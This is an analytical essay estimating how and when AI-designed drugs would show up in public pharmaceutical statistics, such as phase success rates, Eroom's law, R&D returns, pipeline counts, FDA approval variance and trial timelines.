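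Out of 100 candidates that enter Phase I, 54 go on to Phase II, about 18 reach Phase III, and the FDA approves about 12. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for a Phase I study, $13 million for Phase II, and $20 million "and often far more" for Phase III. If each candidate has one study in each phase it enters, the studies for all 100 cost $1.47 billion.

The next step is to raise one success rate by half and leave everything else the same, taking Phase I success from 54% to 81% or Phase II success from 34% to 51%. The last row of the table shows the case where Phase I success rises but none of the extra drugs that get through it work in patients.

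| Case | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Approved | Trial costs | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues' rates | 54 | 18.4 | 11.7 | $1.47bn | $126m |
| Phase I success up by half | 81 | 27.5 | 17.5 | $2.00bn | $114m |
| Phase II success up by half | 54 | 27.5 | 17.5 | $1.65bn | $94m |
| Phase I up by half, extra survivors don't work | 81 | 18.4 | 11.7 | $1.82bn | $156m |

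Improving Phase I success gives the same number of approvals as improving Phase II success, but it costs $351 million more because 27 additional candidates need Phase II studies. If a Phase III trial costs $100 million instead of $20 million, the ranking stays the same and the differences become proportionally smaller. The costs per approval in the first three rows become $251 million, $240 million and $220 million.

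These sums are far below Roland and Baker's $3.1 billion because they leave out the cost of capital, discovery and repeat trials within a phase. They are useful only for comparing one row with another.

Phase II also has more room to improve. Approvals would rise from about 12 to 22 if every candidate passed Phase I, or to 34 if every candidate that entered Phase II passed it instead. Szalay, who works for an AI drug company, writes that cutting the failure rate of every step by 20%, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. With Paul and colleagues' rates, that change raises the share of projects that end in approval from 4.1% to 9.4%, which is consistent with his estimate. Phase II contributes more to this increase than any other stage because most candidates fail there.

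Late failures raise the cost per approval even when the overall success rate stays the same. Roland and Baker modeled two hypothetical companies that each get 10% of their candidates from the start of Phase I to a regulatory filing. Most of the first company's candidates fail early, and 90% of those that reach Phase III succeed. It spends $2.9 billion per approval. The second company loses many more candidates in Phase III and spends $3.5 billion per approval.

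The same trial costs limit how many more drugs cheaper discovery can produce, so tenfold faster discovery would fall well short of producing ten times as many. *DrugGym* puts the cost of reaching a candidate at $13.5 million and the candidate's share of the trials at $14.7 million. At those figures, a company with free discovery could afford about 1.9 times as many candidates on the same budget. If Phase III trials cost $100 million, it could afford only about 1.5 times as many.

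### Why survivors have to work in patients

The gap between the second and last rows of the table depends on why more candidates pass Phase I. If AI has fixed molecules that aim at the right protein but would have been toxic or cleared from the body too quickly, the extra survivors should do as well in Phase II as the others. But if they aim at the wrong protein, passing Phase I means little, since even a sugar pill would pass a safety trial. A Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered drugs, cited by Santoro, found high success in Phase I and ordinary success in Phase II, which is closer to the second row than to the last.

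Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, put this into a formula. They divide candidates into good ones, which the regulator would eventually approve, and bad ones, which it wouldn't. Each stage of testing multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the share of good ones that pass, divided by the share of bad ones that pass. If there is one good candidate for every 100 bad ones, a test that passes 80% of the good and 20% of the bad raises the ratio to four to 100. A test that passes 80% of both leaves it at one to 100, however quickly a laboratory runs it.

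They measure a test's quality by its predictive validity, the correlation between a candidate's score on the test and its result on a more definitive one, ideally in patients. In their simulations, a change of 0.1 in this correlation could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates that a company can screen. They doubt that many people in the industry would notice a difference of 0.1.

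History offers some support for this. Scannell and Bosley quote estimates that chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year after the 1980s and 1990s, and that testing compounds against protein targets became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell compares the gains in research tools to those in computer chips. Yet Eroom's law held throughout. Faster tools evidently didn't reverse the decline in drugs approved per R&D dollar, but many other things changed over the same years, and the decline might have been steeper without the tools.

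Scannell and Bosley's own explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that companies find good drugs where tests in animals or cells predict patients' responses well, and then have less reason to keep working on those diseases. The diseases that remain are those with poor tests. If this is right, AI should raise approvals where it makes predictions about patients more accurate, and do little where it only produces more molecules. Shaywitz points out that public databases already list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, while there are only thousands of marketed drugs.

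Even a test that predicts patients' responses well may not lead to more drug approvals. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the example of osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually predictive rat model. Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases, but only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. In the productivity equation, p is high, but C is high enough to drive companies away.

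### Which statistics would move first

Suppose AI starts producing better and more numerous molecules in 2026, and the first of them reach patients in 2028. Suppose also that Phase I takes two years, Phase II three, Phase III four and review one, including the waits between them. The public measures would then respond in this order:

| Measure | First response | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Time from hit to candidate | 2027 | Faster chemistry |
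| Candidates entering Phase I | 2028 | More candidates, of unknown quality |
| Phase I success rate | 2030 | Safer molecules |
| Phase II success rate | 2033 | Whether more of the drugs work |
| Phase III success rate | 2037 | Whether the benefit holds up in large groups |
| Novel drug approvals and time to approval | 2038 | More or quicker new medicines |
| Approvals per billion dollars | Falls from 2028, recovers from 2038 | Cheaper medicines, if the gain lasts |

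The first measure is skewed because companies choose which projects to publicise, so outsiders hear mostly about the fast ones. Phase II is the earliest stage that provides much information about patients, and it comes five years before approvals.

Approvals per trial dollar would be lower for a decade. With 100 candidates a year and the trial costs above, the industry spends $1.47 billion a year on trials. If AI doubles the number of candidates, spending rises to $1.87 billion in 2028, $2.57 billion in 2030 and $2.94 billion in 2033, while approvals stay flat until 2038. From 2033 to 2037 the industry would get half as many drugs per trial dollar as before AI, and an analyst could easily mistake that for proof that AI had failed.

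Success rates can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Roland and Baker report that over ten years Pfizer raised its success rate from the start of Phase I to approval from 2% to around 20%, mainly by doing better in Phase II. Pfizer had narrowed its range of diseases and paid more attention to the biology of its targets. Lilly's success rate in Phase III rose from 17% in 2005–10 to 78% in 2014–18. AstraZeneca's success rate from candidate selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% to 19% while its number of candidates fell, so a count of new candidates would have suggested a decline.

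### What the model leaves out

The model so far assumes that AI speeds up only discovery. If AI also shortened trials, the effect on approvals could appear much sooner, because drugs already being tested in people would benefit. If AI made a four-year Phase III trial starting in 2026 20% shorter, the trial would finish about ten months earlier, and the drug could be approved around 2030. Teslo, however, expects AI to help trials only marginally without deep regulatory reform.

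Success and speed aren't completely independent, either. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested that better drugs could shorten trials to one year. Teslo objects that recruiting patients and waiting for diseases to progress still take time, and she is right about most chronic diseases. But a trial needs fewer patients to show that a stronger drug works. Under the usual statistical assumptions, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed by three quarters, and Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming.

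Choosing better targets would raise Phase II success directly, but the model has no separate term for this. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, argues that AI has made much more progress in designing molecules against known mechanisms than in finding which mechanisms cause disease. As Shaywitz summarises her evidence, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The model treats every candidate as an independent chance of success, but if one of those targets is wrong, more than 50 drugs may fail together, and if it is right, the later drugs add less value than the first.

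Shorter trials may also increase the number of projects. Teslo cites research on cancer drugs estimating that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. A shorter trial gives a company more years of sales before its patent expires. Faster discovery adds less to those years, because companies usually file the patent only once they have the molecule.

Repurposed drugs can skip much of the process. Researchers look for a new use for a drug that the FDA has already approved, or for one that proved safe but failed to treat the first disease it was tested on. They need no new molecule and may be able to start in Phase II, so a success could reach approval several years before a new molecule designed at the same time. Szalay reports that AI-based repurposing has not been wildly successful so far.

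## Industry-wide drug statistics

In the model above, better molecules first raise the number of drugs entering trials, and last the number of approvals. Public statistics cover both, and some go back decades. None has yet changed in a way that points to AI, although several have changed a lot for other reasons.

### Sixty years of decline

Jack Scannell and colleagues named Eroom's law in a 2012 paper. In the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell estimates that R&D productivity fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, a little more than the eighty-fold fall given above.

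The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, but the industry spent more and more on each one. The approval count alone therefore did not show the decline in drugs approved per dollar.

A decline this steady can also hide improvements. Halving every nine years means losing about 7.4% a year. If AI raised approvals per dollar by 20% once, and the old causes of decline continued, they would erase the gain in less than two and a half years. New tools would have to add 8% every year to keep approvals per dollar level. Flat productivity in the 2030s could therefore mean that AI had no effect, or that it had halted a long decline. To tell these apart, analysts would need to know what caused the decline and whether that cause was still present.

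Scannell thinks a good explanation must account for a decline that was very large and gradual. A single event, such as one stricter law, would more likely have produced one sudden drop. His explanation starts with the success of older drugs. After a drug's patent expires, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the original price and work just as well. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. Nearly all antibiotics reached the market before 1970, and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. A company with a new antidepressant has to convince insurers that the drug is worth many times the price of a pill that already works. Companies therefore turn to diseases on which research has mostly failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

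Those diseases tend to lack good laboratory tests, as Scannell and Bosley argued, and poor tests can stay in use for decades, often because nothing is obviously better. A company that pays for a better test also can't keep the benefit to itself, because once an early trial shows that a mechanism works in patients, competitors can pursue it too. In 2018 companies had around 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials. According to Scannell, nearly everyone involved thinks the cell and animal tests behind those compounds are inadequate.

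Researchers have also given up some productive methods for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new compounds on patients so freely that it would horrify people now.

Other writers emphasise the cost of trials. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, calls the rising cost of clinical development the main driver of the decline. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which puts laboratory and animal work at only 7% of a company's out-of-pocket spending on a new drug and the three trial phases at about 68%. These shares are recent, so they can't show how costs changed over sixty years. But the explanation is compatible with Scannell's, because if existing drugs are good, a new one can offer only a small improvement, and detecting small improvements takes large trials.

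On either account, designing more molecules does little to address the cause. Scannell expected AI to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity. A program that predicts which drugs will work needs training data that resemble the real problem, and he considers the data on poorly treated diseases very bad. He wrote this before today's strongest models existed. Those models can make better use of the data, but researchers still have to collect more from patients.

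### The disputed recovery after 2010

The 2012 paper used data up to 2010, about when the trend broke. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) call this ironic on *Journal Club*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a discussion of *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper by Ringel and colleagues on the years since.

The FDA approved over 50% more novel drugs a year in 2016 to 2025 than in 2007 to 2015. Its *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives an average of 38 a year since 2007. The average for 2016 to 2025 was 46.5, so the average for 2007 to 2015 must have been roughly 30.

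Scannell accepts that approvals per dollar rose after 2010, but he calls the rise modest compared with the earlier fall. He also notes that each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies work more on rare diseases. Half of the 46 drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had orphan status, which is for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. In a count of approvals, a drug for 5,000 people has the same weight as one for five million, so a measure based on patients would show a smaller recovery, or perhaps none.

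Genetics probably explains some of the improvement. When one faulty gene causes a disease, scientists can find the patients who carry it and build a laboratory model that resembles their illness. Drugs that work in the model are more likely to work in people. Common diseases such as diabetes rarely have such a simple cause, and genetics has helped much less with them.

Others doubt that productivity has turned around. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion. It concludes that productivity has stabilised, but that too many drugs still fail late for the improvement to last. The Century of Biology reports that Scannell's more recent work shows Eroom's law continuing steadily.

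Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of years. Approvals rose until 2018 and have not risen since. They averaged 45.6 a year in 2016–20 and 47.4 in 2021–25. If research spending keeps growing while approvals stay level, approvals per dollar fall. Approvals per dollar can therefore show a recovery from 2010 to 2018 and a decline from 2018 to 2025.

AI had no part in the recovery, because the drugs approved in the early 2010s came from chemistry done around 2000 or before. The episode shows how slowly people recognise a change in this statistic. Productivity began to improve in about 2010, the paper reporting the break appeared ten years later, and specialists still disagree about it. A similar improvement caused by AI might take just as long to establish, and proving that AI caused it would be harder still.

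### Returns on research spending

Since 2010, the accounting firm Deloitte has estimated what large drug companies earn on their research. It uses the internal rate of return, the interest rate a bank would have to pay on the research money to match the profits from the resulting drugs. The profits are forecasts for drugs in late-stage development, so this measure can change before a drug reaches the market. The table gives the figures and explanations from Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*.

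| Year | Return | What mainly lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | Single drugs that earned billions a year |
| 2014 | 7.2% | A group of valuable drugs in late trials |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Higher costs, lower forecast sales, slower development |
| 2021 | 6.8% | Covid vaccines and treatments |
| 2022 | 1.2% | Covid products won approval and left the sample |
| 2023 | 4.3% | Obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's drugs |
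| 2025 | 7.0% | The same, above all GLP-1 drugs |

GLP-1 drugs copy a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. The 2025 return would be 2.9% without them, so this one class of drugs accounts for more than half of it. These drugs came from decades of conventional hormone research. Their success shows how profitable a single good mechanism can be, but it is little evidence of whether research in general has become more efficient.

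Returns fell from 6.8% to 1.2% between 2021 and 2022. Deloitte calls the drop partly a statistical artefact, since drug companies' research productivity did not fall fivefold in a year. If AI improved returns by one or two percentage points, nobody could distinguish the effect from changes of this size.

Drug development costs have fluctuated less than returns. Deloitte puts the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of 124%. It says inflation isn't the main reason, but American consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so unless Deloitte has already adjusted for that, the real increase is closer to 50%. Either way, there is no sign that AI has begun to reduce the cost. Costs rose in 2025 at 12 of the 20 companies in the sample, and Phase III trial times rose by 12% in 2024.

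Deloitte expects AI to matter most if it can reduce Phase III failures. It also admits that every edition of its series named a technology, such as genomics or personalised medicine, that was supposed to solve the productivity problem. Each took longer to have a measurable effect than its supporters had hoped.

Financial returns are a poor guide to research for other reasons too. Returns stayed high for decades while approvals per dollar fell steeply, because drug companies' profits grew fast enough to cover the rising costs. According to the OECD essay, returns began to fall only around 2000. In the early 1960s the industry earned about twice as much profit as it spent on research, but it now spends more on research than it earns. Scannell also warns that studies of famous companies tend to find a decline even where the industry as a whole has none. Companies usually attract attention after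 unusual success, and their later results drift back towards the average. Deloitte's series began with the largest companies, so this may explain some of the fall it shows.

Small companies may benefit from AI before large ones do. The Century of Biology points out that small biotech firms do much of the discovery and then sell their drugs to large companies, which pay for the late trials. Laboratory and animal work makes up about 30% of the cost of developing a drug to the end of Phase II, compared with 7% of the full cost of development. The Century of Biology therefore predicts that AI's gains will appear first in the returns on biotech investments. That is plausible, although it was written by an investor in such firms, who has an interest in saying so. Deloitte's sample would largely miss the effect, and some of the gain could be absorbed by the prices that large companies pay for promising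 drugs.

### Output per worker

According to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by ITIF, a Washington think tank, output per hour in the American pharmaceutical and medicine industry fell by 2.4% a year between 2014 and 2024, or about 22% over the decade. In US manufacturing as a whole, it fell by 0.3% a year, or about 3% over the decade. It fell faster in the car, machinery and aerospace industries than in the drug industry.

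Labour productivity measures an industry's price-adjusted sales per hour worked. It does not count discoveries, so it is doubtful that the decline reflects harder science, stricter regulation and a shift towards riskier research, as ITIF suggests. When a company hires scientists whose hours are counted, hours rise immediately but output may not rise for ten years, and the company could raise its measured productivity by dismissing them. Moving production of an expensive drug to another country would lower the American figure, even if the drug were better than any before it.

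This statistic is probably the least useful in the section for detecting AI's effect on research. It could rise because AI made factories run better, even with no new drugs, and it would stay unchanged for years after AI doubled the number of good candidates in laboratories.

### Drugs on their way to approval

A company normally has to file an application with the FDA before it can test an unapproved drug on people in the United States. If AI were already producing many more good molecules, the number of these applications should be among the first official statistics to rise. The FDA received over 3,000 of them in 2025, which it describes as comparable with recent years.

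The agency's figure rules out a doubling, but it is too round to rule out a rise of 5 or 10%. It also isn't a clean count of new drugs, because universities file applications too and some applications are for new uses of older drugs. Companies and researchers submitted about 12,300 trial plans in 2025, over 600 (roughly 5%) more than in 2024. More plans with the same number of applications suggest more trials of existing candidates, which have little to do with discovery tools.

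Citeline uses announcements and other public sources to count the drugs in development worldwide. Lloyd (2026) reported in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* that Citeline's total had fallen by 3.9%, the first drop since the mid-1990s.

| Stage | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 12,704 | 10,929 | −14.0% |
| Phase I | 3,954 | 4,061 | +2.7% |
| Phase II | 3,586 | 3,913 | +9.1% |
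| Phase III | 1,358 | 1,478 | +8.8% |
| All drugs in development | 23,875 | 22,940 | −3.9% |

Much of the drop comes from how Citeline keeps its records. Its staff normally check any drug that has had no news for a year and remove it if work seems to have stopped. They suspended these checks in 2024 while the company rebuilt its data system, so drugs that should have been removed stayed on the list and inflated the January 2025 total. During 2025 the staff worked through the backlog and removed an unusually large number of drugs, nearly all of which had not reached human trials. Lloyd thinks the true total has been fairly flat for several years. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) concludes that growth did stop, but earlier than the headline figure implies. The total has been just under 23,000 since 2024, after almost quadrupling from 5,995 in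 2001.

The increases in the trial phases don't match the pattern expected from AI-designed drugs, which would add to Phase I first and Phase III last. In 2025, Phase I grew the least. The table also counts the drugs in each phase on a single day, so the count depends on how long drugs stay in a phase as well as how many enter it. If every Phase II trial took 9% longer, the number of drugs in Phase II would eventually rise by 9% even if drugs entered at the same rate. IQVIA found that clinical development took 12% longer in 2025 than in 2024, which could explain much of the increase.

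The number of new drug candidates is a better test. Citeline added 4,488 to its database in 2025, 1.3% fewer than the 4,546 it added in 2024. If AI had doubled the output of the world's medicinal chemists by 2025, and companies had taken the extra molecules forward, the number should have risen sharply. The lack of a rise is fairly good evidence against a large industry-wide effect by the end of 2025. But the data have an important gap, because large companies often reveal a drug only when it enters human trials, so most of the earlier-stage drugs in the database come from small companies.

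The number of candidates also depends on factors unrelated to chemistry. Small companies submit about two thirds of all Phase I trials, according to The Century of Biology, and they depend on investors' money, so a fall in funding can cancel out gains in the laboratory. The same essay quotes the head of Formation Bio, a company that uses AI to run trials, as saying that a large drug company once turned down his candidate because it already had more good drugs than it could afford to test. China now supplies 1,373 of the 4,488 new candidates, nearly a third, so growth there could raise the world total even if AI had no effect.

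Counts of new drugs can move in opposite directions in the same year, so a year can look like a record or mediocre depending on the count used. Citeline found that companies launched a record 105 new active substances worldwide in 2025, up from the previous record of 97 in 2021, according to Clinical Leader's *Pharma R&D Annual Review Supplement*. But the FDA's count for 2025 was 46, down from 50 the year before and slightly below its ten-year average.

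### How large a rise would approvals reveal?

From 2016 to 2025 the FDA approved 22, 46, 59, 48, 53, 50, 37, 54, 50 and 46 novel drugs. The average is 46.5 per year, and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year lies from the average, is about 10.4.

Suppose AI raised the average by 20% overnight and for good. That would mean 9.3 more drugs a year, less than the normal variation between one year and another, so a single good year would prove nothing. Averaging over several years helps because good and bad luck partly cancel out. But the old average is uncertain as well, since it comes from only ten years. The standard error of the difference between the old average and the average of n new years takes both into account:

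standard error = 10.4 × √(1/10 + 1/n)

A common rule is to take a difference seriously when it reaches two standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty. Two standard errors come to 21.8 drugs with one new year of data, 11.4 with five years, and 9.3 with ten, which equals the rise that AI has caused in this example. So a lasting 20% improvement would take about ten years to reach two standard errors. The same formula gives the time for other increases.

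| Lasting rise in approvals | Extra drugs a year | Years to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.0 | 80 |
| 20% | 9.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 11.6 | 5 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 3 |
| 50% | 23.3 | 1 |
| 100% | 46.5 | 1 |

A doubling would be obvious after one year, since it is more than four standard errors. A rise of less than about 14% would never reach two standard errors, however long people waited, because the old average is itself too uncertain. For rises between these sizes, the waiting time depends strongly on the size of the rise.

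Ten years is optimistic. The expected difference reaches two standard errors by then, but the actual difference is as likely to be below the expected one as above it, so the chance of having detected a 20% rise is only about half. The calculation also assumes the whole rise happens at once. In the model above, AI-designed drugs arrive over six years or more, and a gradual rise takes longer to detect.

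The ten-year estimate may be too pessimistic because it depends heavily on one bad year, 2016, when the FDA approved only 22 drugs. Without that year, the average rises to 49.2 and the standard deviation falls to 6.2, so a 20% rise would reach two standard errors in two years. If approvals arrived purely at random, the standard deviation would be about 6.8 and the wait about three years. Nobody knows whether the next decade will contain another year like 2016, so the ten-year figure is more cautious. Even on the shorter estimates, the wait begins only when the drugs reach the regulator, after a decade of trials.

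Another weakness of the formula is that it treats the old average as what would have happened without AI. Approvals rose by more than half after 2010 for reasons such as better genetics and more work on rare diseases. If they rose similarly in the 2030s, the increase would be real but might be wrongly attributed to AI.

### The count for 2026

The FDA had approved 46 novel drugs in 2026 by 9 October, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), a tracker whose entries match the agency's updated list, lists 57 by 24 November. That is already more than in any full year since the record 59 in 2018. At this year's average pace so far, the total would reach about 63 by the end of December.

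Neither 57 nor 63 is unusual against the ten-year record. The count of 57 is 10.5 above the average, or about one standard deviation. A final total of 63 would be about one and a half standard errors above the average, and reaching two would take 69. Excluding 2016, a bad year, lowers that threshold to about 62, so a total of 63 would just cross it. The 2026 total may therefore be higher than luck would explain, but the evidence is borderline and depends on whether 2016 is included.

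The annual count also depends on when in the year approvals fall. Laafon counts two approvals in October and ten in November, eight of them between 13 and 24 November. If the FDA had taken seven weeks longer to review those eight, they would have been approved in 2027 and the current count would be 49. Faster review can move approvals from the following year into this one, though only two of the 57 drugs went through the FDA's new priority vouchers.

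The FDA also counts any drug that is new to the United States as "novel," so bringing an older drug to America raises the count as much as inventing a new one. Of the 46 drugs in 2025, 14 had already been approved in another country. Hepcludex, a hepatitis D treatment on the 2026 list, has been on sale in Europe since 2020.

The share of newly approved drugs with new mechanisms has changed little. Hume (2026), in *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, counted 23 among the first 46 approvals of 2026. The FDA identified 20 among the 46 approvals of 2025. The difference is too small to mean much, and the two counts may use slightly different standards.

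No AI-discovered drug had full approval as of October 2026, so such drugs didn't cause that year's rise in approvals. People most often expect the first to be either rentosertib, a lung disease drug from the AI company Insilico Medicine, or zasocitinib. The chemists behind the drugs approved in 2026 used tools from the early 2010s. AI might still have helped with later steps, such as finding patients or preparing documents, but the approval count can't show whether it did.

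If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, that will add one drug to a count that normally varies by about ten from year to year. AI would have to add 22 drugs in a single year to push that year's total two standard errors above the average.

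## What happens when trial and review rules change

Drugs approved in 2025 had typically spent ten years in human trials and review. Some of that time is biological, because doctors have to wait to see how the drug affects patients. The rest depends on how companies, hospitals and regulators organise the work. Governments have changed their rules several times since 2020, and each change is a natural experiment that helps show how much time better organisation could save, with or without AI.

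### Where the ten years go

Published figures give a rough breakdown of the 120 months. Gaps between trials took 17 months in 2024 (IQVIA, 2025), and the IQVIA Institute reported a three-month rise for 2025, which brings them to about 20. Enrolment for all three phases would take about 49 months at the 2025 median of 16.3 months per trial. The FDA took a median of 11.7 months to review novel drugs in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. That leaves about 39 months for everything else.

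| Part of the ten years | Rough length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling patients in three trials | 49 months | More hospitals, AI that finds eligible patients, looser entry criteria |
| Treating and following patients, starting and closing trials | 39 months | Stronger drugs, or earlier signs of benefit that regulators accept |
| Gaps between trials | 20 months | Quicker decisions, overlapping trials |
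| FDA review | 12 months | More reviewers, earlier submission of data, perhaps AI |

The first two rows overlap in practice, because early patients are already taking the drug while the hospital is still recruiting later ones, so the table shows rough proportions. Removing the gaps and the review would shorten the process to 88 months, making it 1.36 times as fast. Halving enrolment time as well would shorten it to a little over five years.

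Enrolment time is the number of patients a trial needs divided by the number of hospitals and by the patients each hospital enrols per month. A trial of 600 people at 100 hospitals that each enrol 0.4 patients a month takes 15 months to enrol. If software that searched medical records for eligible patients raised that rate by a fifth, enrolment would take 12.5 months. Doubling the number of hospitals instead would cut it to 7.5 months. This would cost more, and a company studying a rare disease may already be recruiting everywhere that has patients.

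The gaps between trials have changed more than any other part of the timeline. They peaked at 32 months in 2022, according to Business Wire, and fell to 17 months in 2024, which saved more time than abolishing FDA review would have. Patients' biology didn't change in those two years, so at least 15 months of the delay was organisational, although 2022 was an abnormal year because of the pandemic. O'Dwyer, the IQVIA executive, argues in Applied Clinical Trials that AI may be most valuable here, by helping companies decide sooner and prepare the next trial while the last one is finishing, though IQVIA sells services of this kind.

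The 2025 slowdown shows that the overall median can mislead. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but they take longer than most trials and made up a larger share of those that finished enrolling. IQVIA (2026) also reports that trials became slightly simpler in 2025, with fewer entry criteria and somewhat fewer participants. Suppose cancer trials take 24 months to enrol and others take 12. If the share of cancer trials rises from 30% to 40% while their enrolment time falls to 23 months, the average still rises from 15.6 months to 16.4. AI could therefore speed up every kind of trial while the industry's median enrolment time rose.

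IQVIA also revises its own figures. Its 2025 edition put clinical development in 2024 at 9.3 years, and its 2026 edition gives 8.9 for the same year. An AI tool that saved five months would change the figure by about as much.

### The Covid vaccines

The Covid vaccines are the best evidence of how much time institutions can save when they try. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and within days Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The FDA authorised the vaccine 340 days later.

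| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design to first human dose | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| First dose to start of Phase III | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase III to application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Scientists already knew from earlier research on related coronaviruses which protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna then overlapped steps that companies normally take one after another. It began Phase II before Phase I had finished, and scientists tested the vaccine in monkeys while volunteers were receiving it. The US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, which removed the usual reason for waiting to build up production. The gaps between trials, which take about 20 months for an ordinary drug, nearly vanished.

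Phase III was harder to shorten. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and then enough of them had to catch the virus. Of about 30,000 participants, 196 fell ill with Covid, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group. The wait for cases depends on how common the disease is, so the vaccine makers were fast partly because the pandemic was so bad. Seeing 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo within three months requires a disease rate of about 4% a year. At a tenth of that rate, the same trial would take two and a half years.

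The FDA also asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose. It could have set a shorter period, but rare side effects take time to appear, so the wait wasn't only bureaucratic.

Yudkowsky argues that the design takes a day and the rest is bureaucratic time. That fits these dates poorly if "bureaucratic time" means waiting for a regulator's decision, which took 18 of the 340 days. It fits better if the term also covers limits on the kind of trial that governments permit. Some people argued in 2020 for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers and learn within weeks whether the vaccine protects them. Such a trial might have saved a few months, but testing a small group of healthy young adults would have revealed little about rare side effects or protection in older people.

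Time to market, used as a measure of scientific progress, would have shown a speed-up close to tenfold for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, almost none of it due to AI. The FDA's annual count of novel drug approvals would have missed this, because it covers only the agency's drug centre, while another centre handles vaccines, and because emergency authorisation is not approval. The choice of count also matters in ordinary years. In 2025 the FDA counted 46 novel drugs from the drug centre but 58 novel products from both centres together.

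Meanwhile, ordinary drug development got slower. Hospitals were busy or closed to trial visits, and the gaps between trials peaked in 2022. The emergency showed how fast one group of products can move when governments put it first, but it did not make the whole industry faster.

### The priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which was meant to shorten drug review from 10–12 months to one or two. A drug could qualify by serving one of five national priorities, which include medical need, lower prices and moving production to the United States. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, companies with a voucher talk to reviewers more often and submit parts of the application as they finish them. A panel that includes senior officials then discusses the drug. The standards of safety and effectiveness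 stay the same.

According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than usual. The clearest success was Eli Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron. The FDA (2026) approved it 50 days after filing and 294 days before its deadline, faster than any other entirely new molecule since 2002. But patients in the trials behind that approval took the pill for 72 weeks, ten times as long as the review. By the speed-up formula, cutting review from twelve months to two for every drug would make the ten-year process only 1.09 times as fast.

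The official target of one to two months also leaves out earlier work. The FDA asks companies to send manufacturing data at least 60 days before they complete the application, which brings the total contact with the agency to three to four months. In line with this, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that wants the FDA to end the programme, found that the first seven products took an average of 102 days from voucher to approval (CSPI, 2026). The shortest time was three days, for a cancer drug already in other fast programmes, and the longest was 189.

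Some of the apparent saving would have happened anyway. CSPI found that at least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another expedited programme, and 72% of all novel drugs approved in 2025 used at least one. Drugs with an older kind of FDA voucher, which companies can earn and sell, were approved 3.9 months sooner than under standard review, according to Pink Sheet's *Priority Review Vouchers Post Lower Average Approval Times Than Priority NMEs*. Many voucher drugs should therefore be compared with a review of six to eight months, not twelve. The agency also did not pick the drugs at random. CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the 22 vouchers, and ten went to products of companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

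Speeding up the review of one drug can delay others. CSPI cites reports that the FDA's dermatology staff had to work only on bitopertin, a drug for the rare disease porphyria, and still asked for more time. If other applications waited meanwhile, the programme's net time saving was smaller than its headline figures. CSPI also cites a study that found 38% more safety-related label changes after approval for drugs that went through expedited programmes between 1997 and 2014. Rushed review may not be the cause of the extra changes, because many of these drugs also reach the FDA with smaller trials.

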